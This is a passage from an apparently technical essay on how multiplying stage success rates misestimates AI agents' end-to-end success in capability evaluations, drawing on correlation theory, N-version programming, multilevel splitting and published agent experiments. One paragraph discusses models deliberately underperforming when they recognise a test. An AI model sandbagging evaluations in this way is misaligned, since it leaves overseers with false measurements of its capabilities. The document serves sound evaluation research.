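The formula comes from the covariance between surviving to stage k and passing it. A fraction qₖRₖ₋₁ of all runs do both. If the two were independent, the fraction would be pₖRₖ₋₁, so the covariance is the difference, (qₖ − pₖ)Rₖ₋₁. The covariance also equals ρₖ times the two standard deviations, √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) and √(Rₖ₋₁(1 − Rₖ₋₁)). Setting these two expressions equal and dividing by Rₖ₋₁ gives the formula.

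In the codebase example, both stages have a success rate of 0.5 and the correlation is 0.36. The formula gives q₂ − p₂ = 0.36 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.18, which is the difference between the survivors' second-stage success rate of 68% and the overall rate of 50%. Multiplying by q₁ = 0.5 gives the total error of 0.09.

The effect of rare survivors is easier to see when the correlation is fixed. In the table, only the success rate at stage one changes. Stage two's overall success rate stays at 20%, and the correlation between passing stage one and passing stage two stays at 0.1.

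| Runs passing stage one | Survivors' rate at stage two | Multiplied estimate | True rate | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 10% | 12% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 32% | 2% | 3.2% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.60% | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks as stage one gets harder, because fewer runs are left to contribute to it. The ratio grows because the multiplied estimate shrinks faster than the gap. Dividing qₖ by pₖ shows this directly:

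qₖ/pₖ = 1 + ρₖ √((1 − pₖ)/pₖ) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

The true rate divided by the multiplied estimate is the product of these ratios over all stages after the first. A hard stage raises its own ratio through the first square root and the ratios of all later stages through the second.

The table has no row for a stage one that 0.1% of runs pass, because a correlation of 0.1 would then require more than 100% of the survivors to pass stage two. The largest possible correlation is about 0.063, which occurs when every survivor passes stage two. A correlation of 0.05 would mean that 83% of the survivors pass stage two, though an evaluator might dismiss it as weak.

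Lin and colleagues also derive a simple upper limit on the size of the error, the sum of the differences |qₖ − pₖ|, but it is of little use for long tasks. For 20 steps, each with a 90% success rate among the runs that reach it, they calculate that a constant correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the limit above 1. An error in a probability can never exceed 1, so the limit is then uninformative. The signed sum is exact for tasks of any length.

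It also explains the error in the three-coin example. The correlation is zero at stage two but about −0.58 at stage three, which lowers the survivors' success rate from one half to zero. The stage-three term is 1/4 × (−1/2) = −1/8, which is the entire error.

### Factors that help at one stage and hurt at another

Suppose half of an agent's runs choose a quick plan and the other half a careful one. Quick runs pass stage one 90% of the time and stage two 10% of the time, while careful runs pass stage one 40% of the time and stage two 60% of the time. The average stage rates are 65% and 35%, so the multiplied estimate is 22.8%. But quick runs pass both stages 9% of the time and careful runs 24% of the time, so the true rate is 16.5%. The estimate is more than a third too high because most runs that pass stage one are quick runs, which usually fail stage two.

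A network attack could work like this if a noisy scan quickly finds a way in but also sets off an alarm, and the defenders then lock accounts that the agent needs later. The locked accounts are part of the network's state, and a prepared start would not include them. Trials of stage two from a clean state might succeed 60% of the time whichever plan a run prefers. The multiplied estimate would then be 0.65 × 0.6 = 39%, more than twice the true rate.

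Part of this error comes from how the evaluator defines a pass. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative in which a step counts as passed only if the run can still finish the task afterwards. In their coin example, where the agent passes one step on heads and the other on tails, no run would pass step one, and the product would correctly be zero. But nobody can see during a run whether success is still possible. A milestone check can test for some actions that would ruin the later stages, such as setting off an alarm, but only those the evaluator has thought of.

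A limit on total steps or tokens can also make the multiplied estimate too high, because a run that spends more on one stage has less for the rest. Suppose each run has a 90% success rate at one of three stages, chosen at random, and 50% at the other two. The average stage rate is 63%, so the multiplied estimate is 25.4%, but the true rate of completing all three stages is 22.5%. The overestimate is modest here, but it would be larger if each stage were tested separately with the full allowance.

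The errors can cancel when one factor helps at every stage and another helps at some stages but hurts at others. Suppose that half of the targets in the example of quick and careful runs are hard, and that each success probability on a hard target is a fifth of its earlier value. The average stage rates become 39% and 21%, with a product of 8.2%, and the true rate is 8.6%. Difficulty alone would make the true rate 44% higher than the product, and the choice of plan alone would make it 27% lower. The close match on these targets doesn't show that the estimate would be accurate for the same agent on targets of equal difficulty, where it is much too high.

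When successes are rare, the multiplied estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Two stages that each succeed 5% of the time have a multiplied estimate of 0.25%, but their true joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5% (the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds). The estimate can therefore be at most 0.25 percentage points too high, but up to 4.75 points too low. The correlation between the two outcomes can reach +1 but can't go below about −0.05, because two rare events seldom happen together even when they are independent. Negative dependence can still make the estimate any number of times larger than the true rate, which can even be zero. But if what matters is the chance that a dangerous attempt succeeds, overestimating it by a quarter of a point is much less serious than missing a rate of several percent.

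A multiplied estimate can be too high even without negative dependence between stages, because the stage rates themselves may be too high. This can happen when the prepared starting states are tidier than the states agents leave behind. Lin and colleagues separate these two sources of error for a related quantity, the product of an agent's own stated confidences. In their question-answering experiment, the product was too high because the agents' overconfidence outweighed the positive dependence between steps.

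### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. In *N-version programming*, all the versions run in parallel on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one in a thousand inputs will both fail on one in a million.

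*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why programs written separately don't generally fail independently. It defines θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)², since the programmers worked separately. Over random inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of θ. Failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input, meaning that no input is harder than any other.

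Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, 30% of programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.3%. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 9 inputs in a million, but they actually fail together on 900 in a million.

The mathematics applies to agent evaluation if runs replace inputs and stages replace programs. Eckhardt and Lee's case, in which every program comes from the same population, corresponds to stages that share one success probability, so their covariance cannot be negative. They also doubted an earlier model that used a single correlation factor for the dependence between programs, because the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input. The three-coin example is an extreme case of what a single factor can miss.

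In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs written by different methods, such as different languages or algorithms. Each method has its own function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the chance of a joint failure is the product of the two functions' averages plus their covariance. If one method struggles with inputs that the other handles easily, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than two independent programs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory this way and adds that experimental evidence on deliberately different methods is scarce, especially for large populations of programs. The stages of an agent's task resemble Littlewood and Miller's case more than Eckhardt and Lee's, because each stage tests something different. For agents, though, a negative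 covariance between stages means fewer full successes than the product predicts.

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a simplified missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it among themselves. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 resulting programs passed its own acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

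Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But some inputs made eight programs fail, and programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model had to be rejected at the 99% confidence level. They had expected some parts of the problem to be hard for everyone, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were strikingly similar.

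AI systems that write code show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

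The factor of about four reflects only how many inputs caused a shared failure, not how many programs failed on each. Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group. If a group fails when at least two of its programs do, the expected 115 joint failures across all 1,128 pairs imply that an average group of independent programs would fail on only about 0.3 inputs. The actual groups failed roughly 400 times as often.

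These experiments were about programs and inputs, so they don't measure how strongly an agent's stages are linked. But they show that programs written separately, even by different models and in different programming languages, still shared a source of difficulty. Running each stage trial in a fresh session separates the trials less than that, and it doesn't make the stages of a real run independent.

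### Do correlated errors make full success rarer?

An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* appears to contradict all this. In its derivation, positive correlation between errors pushes the chance of full success below the independent prediction. The task has T steps, each of which fails with probability ε, and the covariance between failures at any two steps is ρε², with ρ above zero. This ρ is a covariance divided by ε², so it differs from the correlations used so far.

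The number of failed steps then has variance Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε². This is correct, and it shows that correlation makes the number of failures more variable. The appendix then infers an upper limit on the chance that every step succeeds:

Pr(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

Two steps that each fail half the time, and always together, refute the stated limit. With T = 2 and ε = 0.5, the covariance of the failures is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so ρ = 1. The stated limit is then exp(−1 − 0.25) = exp(−1.25), or about 0.29, but the true probability that both steps succeed is 0.5.

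A higher variance in the number of failures does not imply a lower chance of no failures. In this example, two steps each fail half the time. If they are independent, the number of failures is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. If they always fail together, it is 0 or 2, with 50% each. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance doubles in the second because more runs have zero failures and more have two.

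The appendix uses the inclusion–exclusion principle for the variance, but applying it to the probability itself gives the right sign for the covariance term. The probability that no step fails is 1, minus the sum of the individual failure probabilities, plus the sum of the probabilities that both steps in each pair fail, and so on. Positive covariance increases the pair probabilities, which are added. If failures are rare and overlaps of three or more are negligible, the probability that no step fails is approximately exp(−εT + ρε²T(T − 1)/2). The appendix has a minus sign before the ρ term instead of a plus.

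The limit also fails when the dependence between steps is weaker than in the example where they always fail together. In the earlier five-stage example with able and weak runs, the average failure rate per stage is 0.82 and the covariance is 0.0576. The limit is about 0.9%, but the true end-to-end success rate is 5.9%.

The discussion section of *Beyond pass@1* goes further and claims that the chance of failing a whole task is at least on the order of ε × exp(ρT). For fixed ε and ρ, that expression grows without limit as T increases, but a probability cannot exceed 1. *Beyond pass@1* concludes from this claim that developers should prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. But if the error rate at each step stays the same, reducing the correlation lowers the rate of full success. In the two-step example, removing the correlation would cut that rate from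 50% to 25%.

Persistent errors do not necessarily make full success less likely. Suppose an agent fails each step 10% of the time until its first mistake, then fails every later step. Its chance of completing five steps without a mistake is 0.9⁵ = 59%, the same as if it returned to a 10% failure rate after each mistake. Persistence changes the success rate only in tasks where a run can still succeed after an error.

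Multiplying step success rates calculated from complete runs gives too low an estimate when runs that have already gone wrong count as failures at every later step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time from a correct state, the success rate over all runs is 90% at step one, 81% at step two and 59% at step five. Multiplying the five rates gives 21%, far below the true 59%. Testing each step from a correct prepared state would give 90% every time, and in this case multiplying those rates would give the correct 59%.

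## Which differences between runs do stage trials miss?

In the last example, a stage trial needs only a correct starting state, because nothing else about the run affects the next step. Most runs carry more from stage to stage, such as a plan, a misread file or a target that happens to be hard. Stage trials miss any such difference that persists through a full run but is missing from the trial's starting state.

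### Where a run keeps its state

A language model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same from run to run. At each step, the model reads its context (the instructions and the transcript of the run so far) and draws its next words from a probability distribution that depends on that context. It has no other memory. If the weights, scaffolding and sampling settings are fixed, two runs at the same point in the same task can differ only in the transcript, the environment (files, running programs, accounts, remote machines) and the remaining allowance of steps or tokens.

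An evaluator who copies all three therefore also copies the latent factor, even without knowing what it is. Starting a stage from a human's solution replaces that factor with whatever the solution leaves behind.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resumed coding agents from copies of this kind. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and rebuilt the agent's files and programs at many points along each run. They then gave the agent only its recorded messages and let it continue for the rest of its 100 steps. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that exact state. As a check, they resumed five runs from the beginning, and the success rates did not differ significantly from those of ordinary runs.

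The number of steps each continuation had left affected the results. Almost a third of the 15,576 continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of trials on ten runs, with a full 100 steps from every starting point, the largest drop in the chance of success moved by more than three steps in four of the runs.

Copying a state can also fail for technical reasons. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands, but this reproduced only 70 of 94 runs exactly because some commands print different output each time. A snapshot saved during the run preserves the files, but it can't restore a remote service that has changed since.

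### What differs from run to run

Each run keeps the same target throughout, so the difficulty of that instance affects every stage. Shen and colleagues ran their main agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. If every task had that success rate, the agent would have succeeded in all eight runs on about seven tasks and failed all eight on none. It actually succeeded in all eight on 77 tasks and failed all eight on 28.

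An agent keeps the plan it chose early until something makes it abandon it. In 35 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues traced, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first change to the code. The agent was usually reading when the drop occurred. In one run, it searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. Of 32 continuations from before that step, 9 succeeded, and of 32 from after it, none did. All the traced runs failed, so their chance of success had to reach zero eventually, and they are weak evidence of how often agents recover from a bad plan.

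A second experiment shows more directly that the saved state carries the plan. For 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues identified a point where starting again looked better than continuing. They then started 240 new runs with only as many steps as the original runs had left, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The 26% is probably somewhat too low, because they estimated it from the same trials they used to choose the points. Even so, agents with identical weights did better on the same task, with the same number of steps, when they started without the earlier history.

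An agent's transcript and files carry more than its plan from one stage to the next. They may include a password the agent noted and will need two stages later, or a half-finished edit that will break a later test. Human-written starting points usually contain neither, so multiplying stage success rates can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

An agent's configuration (its model version, prompt and tools) normally stays the same throughout a full run, so it can cause an error only if the stage trials use more than one. Suppose an agent passes each of two stages 40% of the time with one prompt and 5% of the time with another. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of trials with each prompt, the stage rate is 22.5%, and multiplying gives 5.1%. The true average over the two prompts is 8.1%, and someone who has found the better prompt succeeds 16% of the time. Stage trials run months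 apart can have a similar problem if the provider updates the model in between, because the product then combines success rates from different model versions.

Refusal and deliberate underperformance are harder to classify. If a model refuses a harmful request in every run, or always underperforms because it recognises a test, nothing varies between runs, and every kind of trial, including a full run, gives too low a success rate. If the response varies between runs, it may persist within a run. An agent that writes early on that it is probably in a test rereads that sentence at every later step, and an inherited start copies it. A prepared start removes the sentence but may prompt new suspicion, because a transcript the model did not write, or an oddly tidy machine, can look staged. Runs that refuse at stage one never supply an inherited start, which is correct if the model would also refuse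 in real use. If someone could remove the refusals, for example by further training, the relevant rate is the one without them, which neither kind of start measures.

Sampling noise is the randomness in each draw of words. The noise itself doesn't persist, but its effects can, because a chance choice of words enters the transcript and influences everything after it. *Divergent Paths* (2026) argues for predicting success from an agent's history because, on tasks with mixed results, identical starting conditions produce both successes and failures, so the outcome is decided during the run. Noise that leaves no trace in the state, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects at once, causes no error in the product of stage success rates.

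| Source of variation | Prepared start | Inherited start | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance difficulty | Redraws it if the evaluator pools trials across instances | Keeps it if starts come from all survivors in proportion | Keeps it |
| Plan chosen early | Replaces it with the human's plan | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Transcript and files | Replaces them with the evaluator's | Keeps them if the evaluator copies both | Keeps them |
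| Configuration | Takes whatever the evaluator sets for that trial | Takes whatever the evaluator sets for that trial | Keeps it |
| Refusal or deliberate underperformance | Redraws it, in response to a state the agent did not create | Keeps what the transcript records | Keeps what the transcript records |
| Sampling noise | Redraws it and removes its earlier effects | Redraws it and keeps its earlier effects | Redraws it at each step and keeps its earlier effects |

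### One instance or a population of instances

Whether instance difficulty causes an error depends on which rate the evaluator wants. They may want the end-to-end rate on a single fixed instance, such as one test network, or the average rate over a population of instances, such as the networks of mid-sized companies.

In the codebase example, multiplying the stage rates gives the correct success rate on any single codebase, easy or hard, because its difficulty is constant. Difficulty becomes a latent factor only when we average over both kinds of codebase, where the product was 25% and the true rate was 34%. The agent's plan still varies between runs on a single instance, so holding the instance constant removes only part of the problem.

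The two targets also need different data. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. If an evaluator tests M instances N times each, the variance of the average as an estimate of the population's rate is:

(τ² + s²/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across instances, and s² is the average variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome on a given instance. More runs per instance shrink only the second term. In one simulation, Milletarì and Kundu drew the success probabilities of 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The standard error of the average success rate was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure. With probabilities spread like this, the standard error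 would still be about 0.065 even with unlimited runs on the same 20 tasks.

A hundred stage trials on one test network can therefore give a precise success rate for that network but little information about others. The formula also assumes that the instances are random draws from the population, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. An attacker who can choose targets will not pick them at random either, so the rate on the easier networks may matter more than the average.

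### Drawing starts from survivors

Inherited starts belong to a much older technique called *multilevel splitting*. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951, crediting the idea to von Neumann, as a way to estimate what fraction of particles gets through a nuclear shield that stops nearly all of them. Simulating particles one at a time wastes most of the effort on those that stop early. Splitting replaces each particle that reaches a certain depth with several copies, which then continue independently. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, note that others have since rediscovered the idea many times, including in work on lost packets in telecommunications and on polymer chains.

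One version keeps the number of trials the same at every stage. Applied to an agent, it works like this:

1. Run stage one N times and save the full state of every run that passes.
2. Draw N starts at random from the saved states, allowing repeats, and run stage two from each.
3. Save the states that pass stage two, draw N starts from those, and continue in the same way to the last stage.
4. Multiply the fractions that passed at each stage.

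Subset simulation, a related engineering technique that Au and Beck introduced in 2001, generates new examples of each intermediate event with a Markov chain, a random walk that makes small changes to existing examples. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) presents splitting as subset simulation with only that step changed, so that the method continues the surviving trajectories instead. Splitting suits agents well because the model samples its words afresh in each copy of a saved run, so the copies diverge on their own.

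In the shielding problem, depth is a natural measure of progress, but other systems may lack one. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) notes that standard splitting requires enough knowledge of the system to decide where to place the levels, and proposes an adaptive version. Methods of this family typically score all current trajectories, discard the lowest and replace them with copies of better ones, so the levels come from the simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on such a method, using a numerical score. An agent halfway through a network attack has no obvious score, which is one reason evaluators rely on milestones.

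### When the product is unbiased

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. We can show with a short argument that splitting is unbiased for two stages.

Suppose N₁ of the N runs pass stage one. For each of these N₁ runs, let h be the probability that a new continuation from its saved state passes stage two. If the evaluator starts stage-two trials from these saved states, chosen at random, the expected stage-two success rate is the sum of the h values divided by N₁. Multiplying by the stage-one rate, N₁/N, leaves the sum of the h values divided by N. Averaged over repetitions, this equals the end-to-end rate, the probability that a run passes stage one and then passes stage two from the state it reached. The argument extends to any number of stages, however strongly they depend on one another.

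It also requires the copy to contain everything that affects the rest of the run, including the remaining allowance. Every successful run must pass through the stages in order, as happens automatically in the shielding problem because no particle can get through a barrier without crossing the middle. The evaluator must also draw from all the survivors, not just the cleanest.

Finally, if no run passes a stage, the estimate must be zero, as in Hodgson and colleagues' algorithms. Repeating stage one until a run passes inflates the estimate. Suppose 5% of runs pass stage one and the evaluator runs them in batches of 20. About 36% of batches contain no pass. If the evaluator discards those and uses the first batch with a pass, the average stage-one rate rises from 5% to 7.8%, and the final estimate is more than 50% too high. The argument for the estimate also fails if the evaluator switches to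 a human-written start when nothing passes, or uses the uniform prior in DeepMind's version of the milestone method, which turns no successes in a hundred trials into a rate of about 1%.

The choice of levels affects precision but need not cause bias. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the adaptive estimator is unbiased when each replacement comes exactly from the right conditional distribution. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves unbiasedness for random processes that move in discrete steps, which are more like an agent, whatever score the method uses to rank trajectories.

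But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate in most evaluations. Suppose one run in a thousand finds a sound approach that always passes both stages, while 10% of runs pass stage one with a botched solution that never passes stage two. The true rate is 0.1%. With a hundred stage-one runs, about nine evaluations in ten include no sound run and give an estimate of zero. The rest give an estimate of about 1%, ten times too high. The variance is also about 10% higher than for a hundred full runs. Højmark and colleagues' proof that stage trials never increase the variance assumes the stage estimates are independent. Inherited starts break that assumption when the outcome of stage two depends mainly on which runs happened to survive stage one.

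Subset simulation, an engineering method, has a related problem. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed cases where the method's intermediate levels steer its samples the wrong way. In one, a system fails if the first of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, so the first route to failure is about a hundred times more likely. But the safety margin shrinks quickly at first along the second route and hardly at all along the first until just before failure. The samples therefore gather on the second route, which seldom leads to failure. An agent's milestone can mislead in the same way if weak approaches pass it easily. Breitung also ran the method 500 times on a standard textbook problem and found strongly skewed estimates, so an interval built from their mean and standard deviation would be misleading.

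### Why equal numbers of trials per instance bring the error back

When a test covers several instances and uses inherited starts, giving each instance the same number of trials at every stage brings back the error that inherited starts were meant to remove.

Suppose an evaluator runs stage one a hundred times on each of ten codebases, five easy and five hard, with success rates of 80% and 20% at each stage as before. About 80 runs pass on each easy codebase and 20 on each hard one, or about 500 of the 1,000 runs. If the evaluator then starts 1,000 stage-two trials from these survivors, drawn at random, about 680 pass. Multiplying 50% by 68% gives the true rate of 34%.

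If the evaluator instead runs a hundred stage-two trials on each codebase, starting each from one of that codebase's own survivors, about 80 pass on each easy codebase and 20 on each hard one. The stage-two rate is then 50% and the product is 25%. This is the same result as with human-written starts, even though every start was inherited, because running equal numbers of trials on each codebase cancels the larger share of easy codebases among the survivors.

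Evaluators can pool the stage rates if they give every survivor the same number of copies, as in the original form of splitting. A codebase with four times as many survivors then gets four times as many stage-two trials. If they instead give every codebase the same number of stage-two trials, they have to multiply the stage rates within each codebase before averaging across codebases.

### A test on ten tasks

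Højmark and colleagues compared full runs with stage trials that used inherited starts. They built ten short tasks, four adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one task, the agent follows puzzles through a series of folders, and in another, it calculates how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for the other four. An agent had at most 30 messages per run and had to submit an answer at each stage.

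For each task, the team did a hundred full runs and a hundred trials of each stage. Each trial after stage one started from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous stage, with that run's saved transcript and remaining number of messages. The team graded the same full runs in two ways. Strict grading required a run to submit the correct answer for every stage, in order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer.

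| Task | Stages | Full runs, strict grading | Product of stage rates | Upper limit of the product (97.5%) | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 30% | 36% | 45% | 40% |
| Run to the Moon | 2 | 20% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 32% | 40% | 48% |
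| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 95% | 97% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the product averaged 1.7 percentage points below the success rate of the full runs, which is within the noise of a hundred runs, and only the script task fell outside the interval. Under outcome grading, the success rate was above the upper limit for seven of the ten tasks.

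Those seven misses come entirely from grading, so they are not evidence of the error from shared variation. Each trial started from the state the earlier stages had left, and the product matched the strict rates. In the scavenger hunt, for example, 33 of the 100 full runs reached the right final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Højmark and colleagues attribute the gap to such alternative solutions, which a fixed list of milestones leaves out.

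The good agreement under strict grading only mildly supports inherited starts, because these tasks were a weak test. Agents succeeded at least 20% of the time on nine of the ten tasks, and at such rates shared variation has little effect on the full-run success rate. If an agent passes each of two stages half the time and the correlation between them is 0.1, the true rate is 27.5% and the multiplied estimate is 25%. A rate measured from a hundred full runs has a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points, too large to reveal that 2.5-point difference, so human-written starts might have looked just as accurate. Each task was also a single fixed instance, so the experiment did not include differences in difficulty between instances.

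### The task with seven survivors

The script task is the only one of the ten where success is rare, as it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The agent has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of the hundred stage-one trials passed, and the team judged all seven solutions to be poor. Multiplying the stage success rates gave 0.1%, while full runs succeeded 1% of the time.

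Judging from the published figures, the inherited starts probably led to no successes at stage two. With the uniform prior, seven passes in a hundred give a stage-one rate of 8/102. If stage two had no passes in a hundred, its rate would be 1/102, and the product would be 0.08%, which rounds to the reported 0.1%. A single pass would have given 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%.

When the team reran stage two from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%, which implies that the agent passed stage two about 55% of the time. The agent could evidently do the second stage when it started from good code, but it rarely wrote good code in the first stage. The human-written start removed that handicap and made the estimate about four times the observed rate. Shared variation in ability would have made the estimate too low.

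The small number of starting solutions explains the low estimate better than the team's suggestion that errors compound when trials resume from poor solutions. Poor solutions do not bias the estimate if they are typical of runs that pass stage one, because full runs have to continue from the same kind of code. But if one in seven of those runs writes code good enough to finish, a sample of seven has about a one in three chance of including none of them, and a hundred further trials from the same seven cannot make up for the omission. The upper limit of 0.3% does not account for this, because its formula treats the hundred trials as independent.

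The true rate is also uncertain, because the 1% comes from one success in a hundred runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range includes both estimates, so the experiment cannot show which kind of start gave the closer estimate. Reducing the uncertainty from inherited starts requires more distinct survivors rather than more trials per survivor. At a 7% pass rate, getting thirty survivors would take about 430 runs of stage one.

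## How strongly are stage successes linked in measured AI agents?

Few studies have directly measured how strongly stage successes are linked. Doing so requires recording which stages each run passed, then comparing the share of runs that passed every stage with the product of the stage success rates. Lin and colleagues made this comparison for chains of questions and for an agent in a simulated household, and found no other direct measurement in the literature they reviewed. Several other studies from 2026 published success rates for whole tasks and for their parts, which can be used to estimate the link more roughly. Most of these agents passed individual parts fairly often, so the results are a weak guide to tasks where success is rare.

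### Four questions in a row

Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, to answer chains of four unrelated questions. The questions came from either GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered all four in one conversation or each in a separate conversation, which gave four conditions with 150 chains each.

| Condition | Correct answers | Product of the four rates | Chains with all four correct | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
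|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one conversation | 78.2% | 37.2% | 42.0% | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| Maths, separate conversations | 79.2% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 73.0% | 28.4% | 28.7% | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

Only the maths chains run in one conversation showed a correlation clearly above zero, and multiplying their stage success rates gave a figure about five percentage points too low. This result may be due to chance. Even if no condition had any real correlation, at least one of four such intervals would exclude zero roughly one time in five, and Lin and colleagues did not adjust for this. They suggest that maths reasoning may carry over from one question to the next in a way that trivia does not, but their experiment can't test that idea.

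The questions in each chain were unrelated and shared only the conversation. A hard question was no more likely to follow another hard one, and no answer depended on an earlier answer. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the correlations as a lower bound for agents that act on an environment.

A correlation of 0.089 makes little difference at these success rates, but it would matter if success were rare. The experiment doesn't show whether the correlation would stay the same for much harder stages.

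### Fifty steps in a simulated household

The second experiment used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent finds, moves and uses household objects. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes across 134 games, with at most 50 steps per episode. Lin and colleagues used the simulator's built-in planner to measure the agent's distance from its goal after every step, and counted a step as correct if it did not increase that distance.

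Over the first 20 steps, the product of the step success rates was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had made no wrong step. Over all 50 steps, the product was 13.9%, about half the 27.4% of runs that had made no wrong step. The correlation between passing a step and having passed all the earlier ones was only 0.079, so even a weak correlation can make the product much too low over many steps.

Lin and colleagues ran each game several times, so they could also compare runs of the same game, where difficulty is constant. Within the same game, the correlation fell to 0.035, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.067. So differences between games probably caused part of the correlation, and something that varied between runs of the same game caused the rest.

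The result depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. Lin and colleagues found a within-game correlation of 0.178 when they required an admissible action and 0.395 when they required strict progress towards the goal. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations on these two measures were 0.267 and 0.265, but on the original measure the correlation was 0.021, with an interval that included zero. Almost every step counts as correct on the original measure, which leaves little variation to detect. A milestone in a capability evaluation usually requires real progress, so the higher figures may be the better guide, although a milestone covers many steps.

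The factor of two is not an estimate of the error that the milestone method would make, for two reasons:

- **The runs are a selected group.** Episodes end when the agent succeeds, so those still running at step 50 are nearly all failures. The published counts suggest that the 27.4% describes this group. Of the 249 episodes that failed, about 181 contained a wrong step, which leaves 68, or 27%, without one.
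- **The step rates include runs that had already gone wrong.** A trial from a correct prepared start would leave these out, and would probably give a higher success rate.

In the same counts, only about 10% of the episodes with a wrong step succeeded, compared with about 78% of those without one. Lost progress doesn't seem to explain this gap, because in 60% of the episodes with a wrong step the agent later got back to its earlier distance from the goal. A wrong step may instead be a sign of a hard game or a poor plan. But failed episodes last longer, which gives the agent more chances to make a wrong step, so the comparison exaggerates the link between wrong steps and failure.

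### Whole tasks compared with the product of their parts

Benchmarks that grade parts of a task as well as the whole allow a similar comparison. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital administration tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, an average of 12.6 each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask.

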